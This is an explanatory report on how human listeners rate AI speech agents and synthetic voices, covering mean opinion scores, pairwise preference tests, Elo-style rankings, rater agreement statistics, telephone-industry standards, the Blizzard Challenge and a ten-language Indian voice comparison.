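# Human ratings of AI speech agents on intelligibility, naturalness and overall impression

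## What raters are asked and how their answers become a ranking

A speech agent is an AI system that holds spoken conversations with people. Speech agents answer the phone for dental clinics and hotels, take food orders, and talk with people who just want to chat. Developers can measure some things without asking anyone, such as how long an agent takes to start a reply or whether it booked the right appointment, but they use human raters to judge whether it was pleasant to listen to. A rater hears an agent speak, or talks to it, then scores it or picks the better of two agents. Combining enough of these answers produces a ranking of the agents.

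Published scores are less comparable than they look because they depend on what the raters heard, which question they answered, and how their answers were processed. An agent that scores 4.3 out of 5 in one test may well be worse than an agent that scores 3.9 in another. The agent with the most human voice on a leaderboard may also not be the one callers would choose.

Engineers build speech agents in two main ways. In a cascaded system, speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and text-to-speech (TTS) software reads it aloud. A speech-to-speech model takes in speech and produces speech by itself. The difference can be audible. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* that the TTS part of a cascade has little or no context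 about the conversation, such as whether the current sentence is an apology or the last one was a price. Some agents are also full-duplex, meaning they can listen and speak at the same time. Many rating studies test TTS software alone, outside any conversation.

### Three judgments of one reply

Intelligibility is how well listeners can make out the words spoken. A fairly reliable way to test it is to play the speech, have listeners write down what they hear, and count the mistakes. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words replaced, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words in the original. Aalto University's *Subjective quality evaluation*, a chapter of an open textbook, gives the example of "How to recognize speech?" heard as "How to wreck a nice beach?". The listener has replaced two words and inserted two more, which makes four errors on a four-word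 sentence, an error rate of 100%. Testers can also ask people how clear the speech was, but that measures their opinion, and listeners can be sure they understood even when they have the wrong words.

Naturalness is how natural the speech sounds, which is hardly a definition. Aalto University describes the word as a last resort for when no other adjective fits. Shirali-Shahreza and Penn (2023), in *Better Replacement for TTS Naturalness Evaluation*, ran an ordinary naturalness test, asked the listeners what they thought the word meant, and used the answers to write a list of more specific questions to ask instead. Pandey, Le Maguer and Harte (2025), in *What is Naturalness?*, distinguish human-likeness, which is how much the speech sounds like a real person, from appropriateness, which is how well the voice suits its use. A cartoon robot's voice, for example, can be appropriate without being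 human-like. Human-likeness is the most common reading of the word.

Overall impression is a summary judgment of a voice or a conversation, given as a score or a choice. The most important version for speech agents is conversational preference, which Girard and colleagues define as which agent a listener would rather talk to in a specific conversation.

Ratings of intelligibility, naturalness and overall impression can rank the same agents differently. For example, a patient rings a clinic and asks whether half past nine on Tuesday is free. Agent A replies at once, in a clear but flat voice, "No, that one's gone. The earliest is Wednesday at quarter past ten." Agent B says the same words just as clearly and in a warm, lively voice, but only after three seconds of silence, during which the patient says "Hello?" twice. The agents tie on intelligibility and B's voice is much more natural, but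 many patients would still prefer A. If a tester cuts the silence from the recordings before playing them to raters, the raters have no reason to prefer A.

### Scores out of five

An absolute rating is a score a listener gives to one sample on a fixed scale, usually 1 to 5. The scale grew out of telephone-industry tests. ITU (2003), a guideline on judging sound quality from the UN agency for telecommunications standards, lists the standard labels as 5 Excellent, 4 Good, 3 Fair, 2 Poor and 1 Bad. The average score across many listeners is the mean opinion score, or MOS. If five listeners give a clip 4, 5, 3, 4 and 4, its MOS is 4.0.

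The instruction above the scale can be very short ("rate how natural it sounds") or try to keep other judgments from affecting the score. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026), a test protocol for TTS in Pashto and similar languages, tells listeners to imagine a native speaker and to score naturalness "regardless of any content errors or mispronunciations", because it measures intelligibility separately.

Such details of wording change the scores. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026) played English sentences by American and Japanese speakers to 320 listeners. They varied only the wording of the instruction and gave each wording to a different group. The scores below are native English listeners' ratings of cleaned-up recordings of real people, before the researchers ran them through any speech-generating software.

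| Listeners rated the speech on | American speakers | Japanese speakers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| how natural it sounds | 4.28 | 2.75 | 1.53 |
| how human-like it sounds | 3.95 | 2.89 | 1.06 |
| how natural it sounds as native speech | 3.96 | 2.51 | 1.45 |
| how natural it sounds as non-native speech | 3.96 | 2.91 | 1.05 |

Recordings of real people scored 2.75 out of 5 for naturalness, which is below "Fair". Including the word "human-like" in the instructions narrowed the gap between the accents, even among native Japanese listeners, and for every processed version of the audio. A low naturalness score can therefore mean that a voice sounds mechanical or just that it sounds foreign. The researchers also passed each recording through three resynthesis programs, and the ranking of these programs stayed largely the same whatever the instruction.

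Absolute ratings from different tests don't share a common scale. Listeners tend to use all the grades whatever the quality of the samples, so a middling voice gets fives among bad voices and twos among excellent ones. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) studied this effect in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* by running a series of tests, each with fewer and better systems than the last. Comparing tests across languages is harder still, because nobody knows whether "excellent" and its Finnish or Arabic translation stand for the same level of quality. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025), a guide for people who review research papers, therefore rules out comparing MOS values from separate listening tests. To find out whether a new voice is better than an old one, researchers have to put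 both in the same test.

The average also doesn't show how much listeners disagree. An agent that every listener rates "Fair" has a MOS of 3, and so does an agent that half rate "Excellent" and half rate "Bad". Averaging treats the steps between labels as equal, though the distance from "Poor" to "Fair" may feel larger to listeners than the distance from "Good" to "Excellent".

Absolute ratings, which score a single sample, have a strong advantage over side-by-side tests because they are closer to real use. A person who rings a clinic hears one agent and has no second one to compare it with.

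Listening tests are slow and expensive, so many developers use automatic naturalness predictors such as UTMOS or NISQA. These programs learn from past tests to predict the score listeners would give a new clip. Cooper and colleagues ask researchers to label the output "predicted MOS" because no listener gave that score.

### Choosing between two

In a pairwise comparison, the rater hears two samples and chooses one. Girard and colleagues asked one group of listeners "Which agent sounds more like a real person?" and another group "Which agent would you prefer to talk to?" Design Arena's *Audio Realism Benchmark*, a ranking of TTS systems, uses the instruction "Pick the audio that sounds more human."

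People find comparing two samples easier than scoring them, particularly when the samples are all good. As *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results* (2025) explains, two systems close to human quality may deserve the same grade out of five despite quite different flaws, but a listener who hears both can often say which is better. The drawback is the number of comparisons. With n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 6 agents make 15 pairs and 20 agents make 190.

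A vote also doesn't show how large the difference is. A listener who finds A slightly better than B and one who finds B unbearable cast the same vote for A. Over many votes, large differences produce more lopsided results than small ones, but a lopsided result measures how consistently raters preferred one agent, which can differ from how strongly they preferred it. For example, an agent could lose 95% of its votes because of a faint click that every listener notices and nobody minds much. Testers can ask raters for the size of the difference using a seven-grade comparison scale in ITU's guideline, which runs from "much better" (3) through "the same" (0) to "much worse" (−3). The scale comes with a warning that it may not give the same results as subtracting one five-grade score from another.

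Under forced choice, a rater with no preference must still pick an agent. If she picks at random, her vote adds noise but favours neither agent over the long run. However, a 50–50 result becomes ambiguous. It can mean that nobody could tell the agents apart or that half the raters firmly preferred each one, and a company choosing an agent would want to know which. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026), a study of software that cleans up noisy speech, offers a "No preference" button for this reason, so that raters who hear no difference produce ties rather than a split vote. But a tie button also gives bored raters an easy way to avoid listening closely. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) allows two kinds of tie, "Both Good" and "Both Bad", but scores each as half a win for each side, so the ranking itself does not distinguish between them.

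Most pairwise tests are blind, meaning the rater does not know which system she is hearing. TTS Arena is an arena, a public ranking built from many blind pairwise votes, where website visitors compare synthetic voices. According to its rules, *Ranking*, the site hides models' names because they change how people hear the voices. With speech, hiding the names is not always enough, since a regular user knows her agent by its voice. Gosai and colleagues collect votes from people who are already talking to one model, so they give that model a new voice whenever a comparison comes up. Like Design Arena, they also match the two voices by gender, so that a preference for male or female voices is not mistaken for a preference between the models.

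Playing order can affect ratings. Within a pair, the sample that plays first may have an advantage, and Gosai and colleagues measured a slight one. Researchers can randomize the order or, as Girard and colleagues did, play every pair in both orders to different listeners. Over a whole session, raters learn what to listen for and then get tired. Aalto University recommends a new random order for each listener, which spreads both effects evenly across the samples but does not improve tired raters' judgments.

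### Hearing a call and holding one

Raters can do all of this by listening to recordings, without ever speaking to an agent. Participants hold the conversation themselves. Telephone engineers have long tested listeners and participants separately, and they word the question differently for participants, who see "Opinion of the connection you have just been using" followed by the five grades. ITU's *Mean opinion score (MOS) terminology* sets out distinct terms for listening, talking and conversational quality scores so that people don't confuse them.

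The two differ more for speech agents than they did for telephone lines. In the clinic example, the patient waits through the three seconds of silence. Someone listening to a complete recording of the call hears the silence but isn't waiting for an appointment, and someone who hears only the reply doesn't know about the silence. *Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation* (Bailly, André and colleagues, 2025) lists timing among the qualities that tests against fixed recordings risk missing. It cites a telephone standard that recommends keeping one-way delays below 400 milliseconds for a conversation to flow, and adds that a reply can also come too fast.

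Participants' ratings have their own problems. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview* describes a test in which a person attempts the same task, such as booking a dental check-up, in two live calls with hidden models and then says which conversation she preferred. She may mumble in only one of the calls, and by the second she has already practised the task. Her choice also depends on things other than the voice, such as whether the booking went through. Only she can judge the calls as a participant, whereas a tester can play a recording to fifty people and count how many agree. Bailly and colleagues expect the judgments of participants and outside observers to complement each other, which seems right as long as neither is used as a substitute for the other.

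### From votes to Elo scores

The simplest way to rank agents from pairwise votes is by win rate, the share of comparisons each agent won. This works if raters compare every pair of agents equally often. In an arena they don't, because new agents are added all the time, and an agent compared mostly with weak opponents will have an inflated win rate.

The usual solution is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each agent a single number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

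chance that a rater picks A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is about 2.718. Equal strengths give 1/2, and as a pulls ahead of b the chance climbs towards 1. Some texts, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) among them, write the same model with positive strengths p and q and a chance of p / (p + q). The two forms agree if p = e^a and q = e^b. In the second form an agent of strength 2 beats an agent of strength 1 two times out of three.

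Few leaderboards print these raw strengths. They stretch them onto the scale that chess players use and publish the result as an Elo score. The formula becomes

chance that a rater picks A over B = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo of B − Elo of A) / 400))

Suppose A has 1,050 points and B has 950. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to the power −0.25 is about 0.56. The chance that a rater chooses A over B is then 1/1.56, or about 64%, which may be a smaller advantage than readers expect from the scores. A lead of 50 points gives a 57% chance, 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%, or odds of ten to one.

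In practice, a computer works backwards from the votes, searching for the strengths that would have made those votes most probable. With only two agents, a formula gives the gap directly. If A won 64 votes of 100, the best-fitting gap is 400 × log10(64/36), which is 100 points. With more agents, the model can also estimate the gap between two that nobody has compared. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A leads C by 200 and should win 76% of the votes between them.

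The model assumes that one number per agent is enough, which is convenient but also its weakness. If raters choose A over B for its quick replies, B over C for its warm voice, and C over A because it gets names right, no three numbers can reproduce those preferences. The model will return three similar scores, and the table won't show why they are similar.

Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 500 points to every agent changes no prediction. Each arena therefore chooses its own fixed point. TTS Arena centres its ratings on 1,500. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* fixes one OpenAI model, GPT Realtime 1.5, at 1,000, and Gosai and colleagues fix Qwen 3 Omni at 1,000. A score of 1,060 in one arena therefore can't be compared with 1,060 in another, just as a 4.3 in one listening test can't be compared with a 4.3 in another. If a new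 agent has won every vote so far, its best-fitting strength is infinite, so TTS Arena pulls such ratings slightly towards the average until more votes come in.

Chess ratings change after each game, so the final rating depends on the order of the games. *SciArena* (2025), an arena for AI answers about scientific literature, gives this as its reason for fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes together. The basic model doesn't allow for ties, so SciArena counts every vote twice, with a tie counted once as a win for each side.

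A score from a limited number of votes is an estimate, and a confidence interval gives a range for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a common method: draw a new set of votes at random from the old one, allowing repeats, recompute all the scores, and do this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the thousand results is the 95% confidence interval. If A beats B in 64 of 100 votes, the interval for its win rate is about 55% to 73%, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 30 to 175 points. With ten times the votes and the same win rate (640 of 1,000), the Elo interval is about a third as wide, from about 78 to 123 points.

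*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of a well-known chatbot arena, notes that when two agents' intervals overlap, it is difficult to tell which is better. The overlap may only mean that there were too few votes, and Cooper and colleagues warn reviewers about papers that mistake this for evidence that the agents are equal. TTS Arena sorts its table by the lower end of each interval, so a model cannot reach the top on a few lucky wins. The interval accounts only for chance in which votes were collected. If the question was badly worded or the agent had an unpopular voice that day, more votes will produce a narrower interval around the wrong answer.

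### How far raters agree

A win rate of 64% can reflect very different levels of agreement among raters. Suppose many raters compare A and B on a hundred different replies. They might all prefer A on the same 64 replies and B on the other 36, or they might split 64 to 36 on every reply. The Elo gap is the same in both cases, but in the first, raters are all responding to something in the replies that a developer could identify. Measures of inter-rater agreement, the extent to which different raters give the same judgment of the same sample, distinguish the two cases.

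Percent agreement, the simplest measure, is how often two raters who judged the same sample give the same answer. It is 100% in the first case and 0.64² + 0.36², or about 54%, in the second. Raters who picked A 64% of the time without regard to the reply would also agree 54% of the time, by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It equals 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance), so perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative number. In the second case, observed and expected disagreement are both 46%, so alpha is 0. On a five-point scale, alpha can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, and it can be calculated even when raters skipped some samples. A ranking can still be informative when alpha is 0. A's lead in the second case is real, even though the raters agree no more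 than chance would predict on which replies A did better on.

For scores, the usual measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance (spread) in ratings that comes from real differences between samples and not from raters or noise. If S is the variance from those differences and N is the variance from everything else, the ICC for one rating is S / (S + N). If S is 0.3 and N is 0.7, the ICC is 0.30, and we learn rather little about the sample from a single rater's score. Averaging over k raters leaves S unchanged and divides N by k, so the ICC for an average is S / (S + N/k). With ten raters, that is 0.3 / 0.37, or 0.81. A paper that reports an ICC of 0.81 and one that reports 0.30 may therefore have found the same level of agreement, so it matters whether a reported ICC is for one rating or an average. Versions of the ICC also differ in whether they count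 it as disagreement when one rater is consistently stricter than another.

Split-half correlation measures the same thing with less theory. Researchers divide the raters at random into two halves, average each half's ratings for each sample, and correlate the two lists of averages. Because the halves may agree closely by chance, researchers usually repeat this with many random splits and take the mean correlation.

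The Spearman–Brown formula connects all these figures. If one rater's scores have reliability r, the average of k such raters has reliability

k·r / (1 + (k−1)·r)

With r = 0.3 and k = 10, this is 3 / 3.7, or 0.81 again. Twenty raters would give 0.90, so the second ten add far less than the first. The formula also corrects the split-half figure, which describes only half the panel. With k = 2, a correlation of 0.6 between the halves becomes 1.2 / 1.6, or 0.75, for the full panel. The formula assumes that the extra raters resemble the existing ones and make their errors independently. Averaging more ratings does not remove a bias that all the raters share, such as a dislike of the same accent.

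If the average score from twenty raters has a reliability of 0.90, another panel of twenty would very probably rank the samples in much the same order. Individual raters can still disagree, because the reliability of any one rater is only 0.3. A single caller may therefore not share the panel's view of an agent.

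## Telephone-industry listening tests and the Blizzard Challenge

The five-grade scale comes from engineers who wanted to measure the quality of telephone lines. A person spoke at one end, the equipment slightly degraded the speech, and listeners at the other end graded the result. Listeners did not need to judge whether the speech sounded human, because a person had spoken it. ITU's rules for these tests, Recommendation P.800, are still in force. The current version, *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), added a procedure for comparing two samples.

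P.800 tests take place in a laboratory. Naderi and Cutler (2020) explain in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation* that keeping the room and equipment constant makes the ratings more reliable but less representative of ordinary telephone use. In one variant, listeners hear the clean original and then the processed version, and grade the damage from "inaudible" to "very annoying".

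That variant needs an original, which synthetic speech doesn't have. A developer can record an actor reading the same sentence, but that reading is only one of many good ones, so listeners have to decide for themselves what the synthetic voice should have sounded like.

### Eight questions about a talking machine

By the early 1990s, telephone customers could hear machines read out weather forecasts, directory entries and mail-order details. ITU (1994) responded with Recommendation P.85, a listening test for "voice output devices". Listeners answer questions about the information in a message before they rate the voice on one or more scales.

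*ITU-T Overall Quality Test*, a page in a 1997 European handbook on speech technology, describes the eight scales proposed for the test in 1993.

| Scale | What listeners judged | Answers run from |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Whether the voice "could be used for such an information service by telephone" | yes, or no |
| Overall impression | The quality of the sound they had just heard | "excellent" to "bad" |
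| Listening effort | How much effort understanding the message took | "complete relaxation possible, no effort required" to "no meaning understood with any feasible effort" |
| Comprehension problems | "Did you find certain words hard to understand?" | "never" to "all of the time" |
| Articulation | "Were the sounds distinguishable?" | "yes, very clear" to "no, not at all" |
| Pronunciation | "Did you notice any anomalies in pronunciation?" | "no" to "yes, very annoying" |
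| Speaking rate | The average speed of delivery | "much faster than preferred" to "much slower than preferred" |
| Voice pleasantness | "How would you describe the voice?" | "very pleasant" to "very unpleasant" |

The list doesn't include naturalness, and pleasantness is no substitute, because a pleasant voice can be obviously mechanical. The "overall impression" question is about sound quality. The acceptance question is closest to what a company buying a speech agent wants to know, because it concerns the voice in a particular job.

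In the proposal, the best grade for quality is 1, whereas in P.800 it is 5. The best grade for speaking rate is in the middle of the scale, so ratings of too fast and too slow can cancel out in the average. The handbook recommends looking at the spread of ratings on each scale as well as the average.

Messages lasted 10 to 30 seconds. In the handbook's example, a Miss Robert learns that her size 11 running shoes will arrive in a week, and hears a reference number and a price of 319 francs. Listeners heard each message twice, answered the content questions after the first playing and filled in the scales after the second. The analysts paid little attention to the content answers, so the questions were probably there to make people listen as a customer would. Each group of listeners took about an hour to rate four synthetic voices and three reference conditions. Most later researchers have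 used a much quicker method, in which listeners give a single grade to a single sentence.

### Listeners at home

Recommendation P.808 adapts the five-grade test for the internet, with paid workers listening on their own devices wherever they are. ITU (2021) describes the method as complementary to laboratory tests. An earlier edition gives examples of a qualification job and a training job that workers complete before rating.

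Naderi and Cutler turned the P.808 recommendation into free software. It tests each worker's hearing and checks that she is wearing both earpieces. To check that her surroundings are quiet enough, it has her pick the better clip in each of four pairs. The clips she rates include a gold question, to which the testers already know the right answer, and a trapping question, which checks that she is paying attention. The software discards her ratings if she fails these checks, skips part of a clip or gives nearly the same grade to everything. Girard and colleagues used P.808 controls in their study of customer-service voices.

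Naderi and Cutler checked whether home listeners agree with laboratory listeners, using 200 recordings that a laboratory had already tested. The recordings covered 50 kinds of transmission damage, and the laboratory had 96 votes for each kind. Naderi and Cutler drew 96 home listeners' votes at random for each kind, and repeated this ten times. The resulting scores had an average correlation of 0.95 with the laboratory scores and typically differed from them by about a quarter of a grade.

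They also ran one test on five separate days, with about 89 new workers each day. The workers rated four programs that remove background noise, along with the untreated noisy speech. One program came first every day and another came last. The middle two were never more than 0.03 of a grade apart. They tied on one day, and which of them scored higher varied across the other four. All the scores also rose or fell together from day to day. When the researchers treated each day's test as a single rater, the ICC was 0.72 for the raw scores and 0.91 after they subtracted that day's score for the noisy speech. A program's improvement over the noisy speech was therefore more repeatable than its raw score.

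The quality controls seem to matter a lot. Across the five days, ratings from submissions that passed the gold question had an ICC of 0.71, against 0.06 for those that failed it. Some of that gap may come from the smaller number of failed submissions, since averages of fewer ratings are noisier, and Naderi and Cutler warn against reading it as the exact effect of the control. All of these recordings started as human speech, so the results show that P.808 can reproduce laboratory judgments of damaged speech, but not that one grade captures what people think of a synthetic voice.

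### Typing and rating in the Blizzard Challenge

The best-known use of these methods on synthetic voices is the Blizzard Challenge, which researchers have run since 2005. Teams build voices from the same recordings, synthesize the same test sentences and submit them to one large listening test. *Measuring a decade of progress in Text-to-Speech* (2014) traces the idea for the challenge to similar contests in speech recognition. Without shared recordings, a system built from a professional actor's voice would have an advantage unrelated to its software.

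Blizzard measures intelligibility by the word error rate in what listeners type. Listeners grade naturalness separately, from 1 to 5. According to Bailly and colleagues, the challenge has also used five-grade scales for overall quality and similarity to the original speaker.

Ordinary sentences make the typing test too easy because listeners can guess words they didn't hear clearly. A listener who hears "She put milk in her" followed by a blur will type "tea" or "coffee" and may well be right, which raises the voice's score. SynSIG, an international interest group for speech synthesis researchers, lists two kinds of material that limit guessing. The modified rhyme test uses sets of words that differ by a single consonant, such as "bat", "bad" and "back". Semantically unpredictable sentences are grammatical but make no sense. In "The calm road ate the blue hour", a listener can guess that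 a noun follows "blue" but not which one.

When listeners type what they hear, their answers can be checked against the actual words. They can't raise a voice's score by being generous, and their errors show which words they misheard. A rating has no right answer, and it depends on what the listener expected and how they understood the question.

A system can easily score well on one measurement and badly on the other. Suppose a TTS system reads "Tuesday" as "Thursday" in a smooth, pleasant voice. A listener who hasn't seen the text has no reason to mark it down for naturalness, but her typed answer won't match the original. With an old-fashioned robotic voice, listeners may type every word correctly but grade its naturalness 2.

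Asking listeners to type what they hear also has weaknesses. Nonsense sentences are harder to remember than ordinary ones, so some errors come from forgetting words rather than mishearing them, and organisers have to decide how to score misspellings. Nonsense sentences also make a voice seem harder to understand than it would be on a real call, where the caller has context, such as knowing that she is booking a dental appointment. With ordinary sentences, once most voices are easy to understand, word error rates cluster near zero and no longer distinguish between systems.

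Naturalness grades have now reached a similar ceiling. Bailly and colleagues report that in the 2023 challenge, listeners who graded isolated sentences on a single scale could not distinguish current systems from human recordings. Closer comparisons of parts of the same sentences still revealed faults.

### The MOS-X questionnaire

In the early 2000s IBM developed the MOS-X, an expanded version of an older questionnaire about intelligibility and naturalness called the Mean Opinion Scale (not to be confused with the Mean Opinion Score, also abbreviated MOS). Polkosky (2003) explains in *Measuring Listener Impressions of Synthetic Speech* that those two qualities had been enough to tell poor voices from good ones in the early days. By 2003 most voices were quite intelligible, and IBM added questions about prosody (the pitch, loudness and emphasis of speech) and social impression (how the voice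 comes across as a speaker).

The questionnaire shows the influence of speech therapy. Polkosky points out that people form negative impressions of speakers whose disorders disrupt prosody or the way one sound runs into the next, and that synthetic speech has the same kinds of faults. IBM used the questionnaire to compare its old female voice with a replacement it released in August 2002. The new voice scored substantially higher on all four scales. However, IBM was testing its own product, and a gain on every scale doesn't show that the scales measure different things.

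The developers ran six experiments between 1999 and 2002 and report that the MOS-X is reliable, valid and sensitive. For a questionnaire, reliability usually means that a person who gives a high answer to one question on a topic such as prosody also gives high answers to the other questions on that topic. This differs from inter-rater agreement, because two listeners can each answer consistently even if one likes the voice and the other dislikes it.

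The intelligibility part is also still a rating, so it can't replace a typing test.

### Objections to the five-point score

A MOS depends on the other samples in the test. Cooper and Yamagishi studied this with progressively smaller and better line-ups, and Sébastien Le Maguer, Simon King and Naomi Harte looked for the effect in the Blizzard Challenge. They repeated part of the 2013 listening test, then added modern systems and left out weaker ones. The scores changed with the line-up, and the researchers concluded that the MOS is a relative score, even though listeners rate each sample by itself. *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a notice about the work from Ireland's ADAPT Centre, connects the problem to the arrival of much better neural systems such as WaveNet and Tacotron.

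Blizzard's organisers already knew that listeners' use of the scale could shift between tests. A recording of a real speaker gives listeners a fixed reference for the top of the scale, but below that they have only the other entries for comparison. In 2009 the organisers therefore included three systems from earlier years as benchmarks.

Shirali-Shahreza (2023) found in *How Should We Define Voice Naturalness* that when a test does not define naturalness, participants use their own definitions, which differ and sometimes contradict each other. If one listener rates perfect diction as natural and another marks it down because real people mumble, the average of their grades reflects neither opinion.

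Even human speech has no fixed level of naturalness. In *Rating Naturalness in Speech Synthesis*, Dall, Yamagishi and King (2014) asked people to rate spontaneous speech, sentences read aloud and written sentences, with instructions that emphasised conversation, reading or naturalness in general. Participants rated spontaneous speech from a conversation as more natural than read prompts. This is a problem for any test that uses a read sentence as its human benchmark, because a synthetic voice could match the benchmark and still sound like someone reading aloud rather than having a conversation.

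It is often unclear from published papers which question listeners answered. *Stuck in the MOS pit* (Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) surveyed conference papers from 2021 and 2022. Most didn't report the labels on the scale, the size of its steps or the instructions to listeners. Many left it unclear whether listeners had rated naturalness or overall quality.

Isolated clips also leave out interaction. In *Contextual Interactive Evaluation of TTS Models in Dialogue Systems* (2024), Wang, Székely and Gustafson had 21 people play a guessing game with a speech agent that used three TTS models in turn. One side thought of an animal and the other had up to ten yes-or-no questions to identify it. The language model and the game stayed the same, and the developers had trained all three TTS models on the same man's speech, so the voices sounded much alike. One model could adapt its delivery,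 speaking faster, at a higher pitch and more enthusiastically after a run of correct guesses, and muttering filler phrases as if to itself. Each person played four games with each model, filled in a questionnaire after each set and gave an overall preference in an interview at the end.

The participants clearly preferred the adaptive model, and five of them called it "human-like" without prompting. But their questionnaire ratings of naturalness, intelligibility and prosody didn't differ significantly between the models. Perceived intelligence was the only one of the eight questionnaire measures that did, and eight independent measures would produce at least one such result about a third of the time even if the models were identical.

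The study is too limited to show that rating scales don't work in conversation. It had only 21 participants, and about a fifth of the interactions had a few problems with speech recognition, turn-taking or the replies. Participants also used the scales very differently from each other, which made small effects hard to find. Still, the same people in the same sessions gave a fairly clear answer when Wang and colleagues asked which system they would choose for more games. Ratings of isolated clips could not have reflected the adaptation, because a single clip doesn't contain a winning streak.

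Researchers can learn little about long exposure to a voice from a few games in a laboratory. A breezy greeting that listeners find charming at first may become unbearable within days. Bailly and colleagues call for studies that follow the same listeners over time to see how they get used to a voice.

### What defenders of MOS can say

There is a fairly good reply to the first objection. If all the systems are in one test, their order can be informative even if every score would have been lower alongside different systems. When researchers retested samples from many past challenges, including Blizzard, in one large new test, the new scores correlated strongly with the old ones within each challenge. Bailly and colleagues, who object to relying on MOS alone, grant that Blizzard's consistency has made it possible to compare TTS systems over the years.

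Absolute ratings are also cheap, simple and easy to scale, which is why developers keep using them. Better tests cost more, and a team that can't afford one will probably run no listening test at all.

This defence needs enough independent listeners. In the 2013 Blizzard data, the results of significance tests on naturalness became stable only with more than 30 listeners, but many papers use fewer than 20. A large number of ratings can hide a shortage of listeners, because fifty grades from one strict listener contain less information than one grade from each of fifty listeners. In *MOS vs. AB*, a replication study of absolute ratings and pairwise tests, Finkelstein and Clark (2023) argue for clustered standard errors, which account for related ratings when estimating uncertainty.

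More listeners don't help with the other objections, since they would still be grading single sentences for a quality that nobody has defined.

### Repair the scale or change the test

Some recent proposals keep the rating scale but try to hold the context of each rating constant. *MUSHRA-1S* (2025) adapts MUSHRA, a method in which listeners rate several versions of a clip side by side, including a hidden high-quality reference and a deliberately poor version called an anchor. The new variant presents one system at a time with the same reference and anchor, so a system's score should depend less on which other systems are tested. However, listeners can no longer compare systems directly, and in TTS tests they may mark down a good reading simply because it differs from the recorded reference.

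*Position* (2025), a paper on responsible TTS evaluation, calls for standardized benchmarks and transparent accounts of how researchers got their scores. *PashtoTTS-Bench*, for example, calls for 16 native speakers, allows a pilot with 12, and requires any table based on fewer than 16 to be labeled preliminary. This is more honest than the reporting in most papers, though 16 listeners is still well short of 30.

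Bailly and colleagues would rather change the test, as they argue in a 2025 paper that came out of a seminar that January at Dagstuhl, a German research centre. The seminar's report, Dagstuhl (2025), says synthetic speech is now so human-like that "its evaluation as a separate entity is no longer meaningful". This may be true of single sentences in English, but it is much harder to argue for languages with little training data. Bailly and colleagues themselves caution that good results in major languages don't always carry over to other languages.

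They also object to using recordings as the gold standard. Human speakers slow down when a listener is confused and speak up when a train goes past, which a recording can't do. A synthetic voice that equals the recording has therefore matched only part of what human speakers do.

They propose choosing the measurement to suit the job instead of using one universal score. Listeners can press a key whenever something sounds wrong, which shows a developer where the fault is. They can also move a slider as they listen, or repeat the speech aloud while researchers time how far behind they fall. For agents that people use to complete tasks, researchers can measure completion times and mistakes. Other testers have since written scales for whole conversations and for turn-taking.

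Pandey and colleagues want to keep the word "naturalness" and define it properly, although some researchers would drop it as too vague to be useful. They start from the needs of the various people who build and use synthetic voices, whereas earlier work started from listeners' guesses. They still consider human-likeness an important goal and divide it according to use, but they add appropriateness because they think human-likeness isn't sufficient by itself. All three also signed the Bailly paper, and the two positions are fairly compatible, since judging whether a voice is appropriate requires knowing what it is for.

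Such tailoring makes results harder to compare. A dental clinic could time its calls, count wrong bookings and ask regular patients again after six months whether the voice had become irritating. It would learn more about its own agent this way than from any Blizzard table, but its results would be of almost no use to a publisher choosing a voice to read novels.

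## Pairwise comparison of synthetic voices in ten Indian languages

Scores out of five for single sentences no longer distinguish between the best synthetic voices, but listeners can often say which of two they prefer. AI4Bharat, a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, used pairwise comparison for *SpeechArenaBench*, released with a study in April 2026. More than 1,900 native speakers made over 120,000 comparisons between seven text-to-speech systems, which read out 5,357 sentences in Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu.

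The raters also compared each pair of voices on six qualities. These comparisons provide an explanation for the study's ranking, but the explanation is less trustworthy than the ranking itself.

### Sentences, raters and votes

Five of the seven systems come from Google, OpenAI, ElevenLabs, Cartesia and MiniMax. The other two are Bulbul, from the Indian company Sarvam, and IndicF5, from AI4Bharat, which also ran the comparison. AI4Bharat therefore had an interest in the result, but the raters did not know which systems they were hearing.

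The sentences cover 16 subject areas, from news to science teaching, and come in three forms. Normalized sentences have every number and formula written out in words. Symbolic sentences keep the digits and operators, so the system has to work out how to read them. Code-mixed sentences include English words, as everyday Indian speech often does. A Hindi example is "Meeting kal ke liye postpone ho gayi hai" ("The meeting has been postponed to tomorrow"). AI4Bharat also added tongue twisters, extreme repetitions and 100 expressive utterances. Many of these sentences are harder than anything a dental clinic's agent has to say, which helps to distinguish between good systems but makes failures more common than they would be on ordinary calls.

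AI4Bharat screened its raters, whereas open arenas let anyone who visits their website vote. Applicants had to pass a listening test in which they told sounds apart, then justify some choices using AI4Bharat's list of qualities. AI4Bharat also trained them on its guidelines and paid those who got through. This process keeps out careless voters, but it also teaches raters what the researchers think good speech is, which callers have not been taught.

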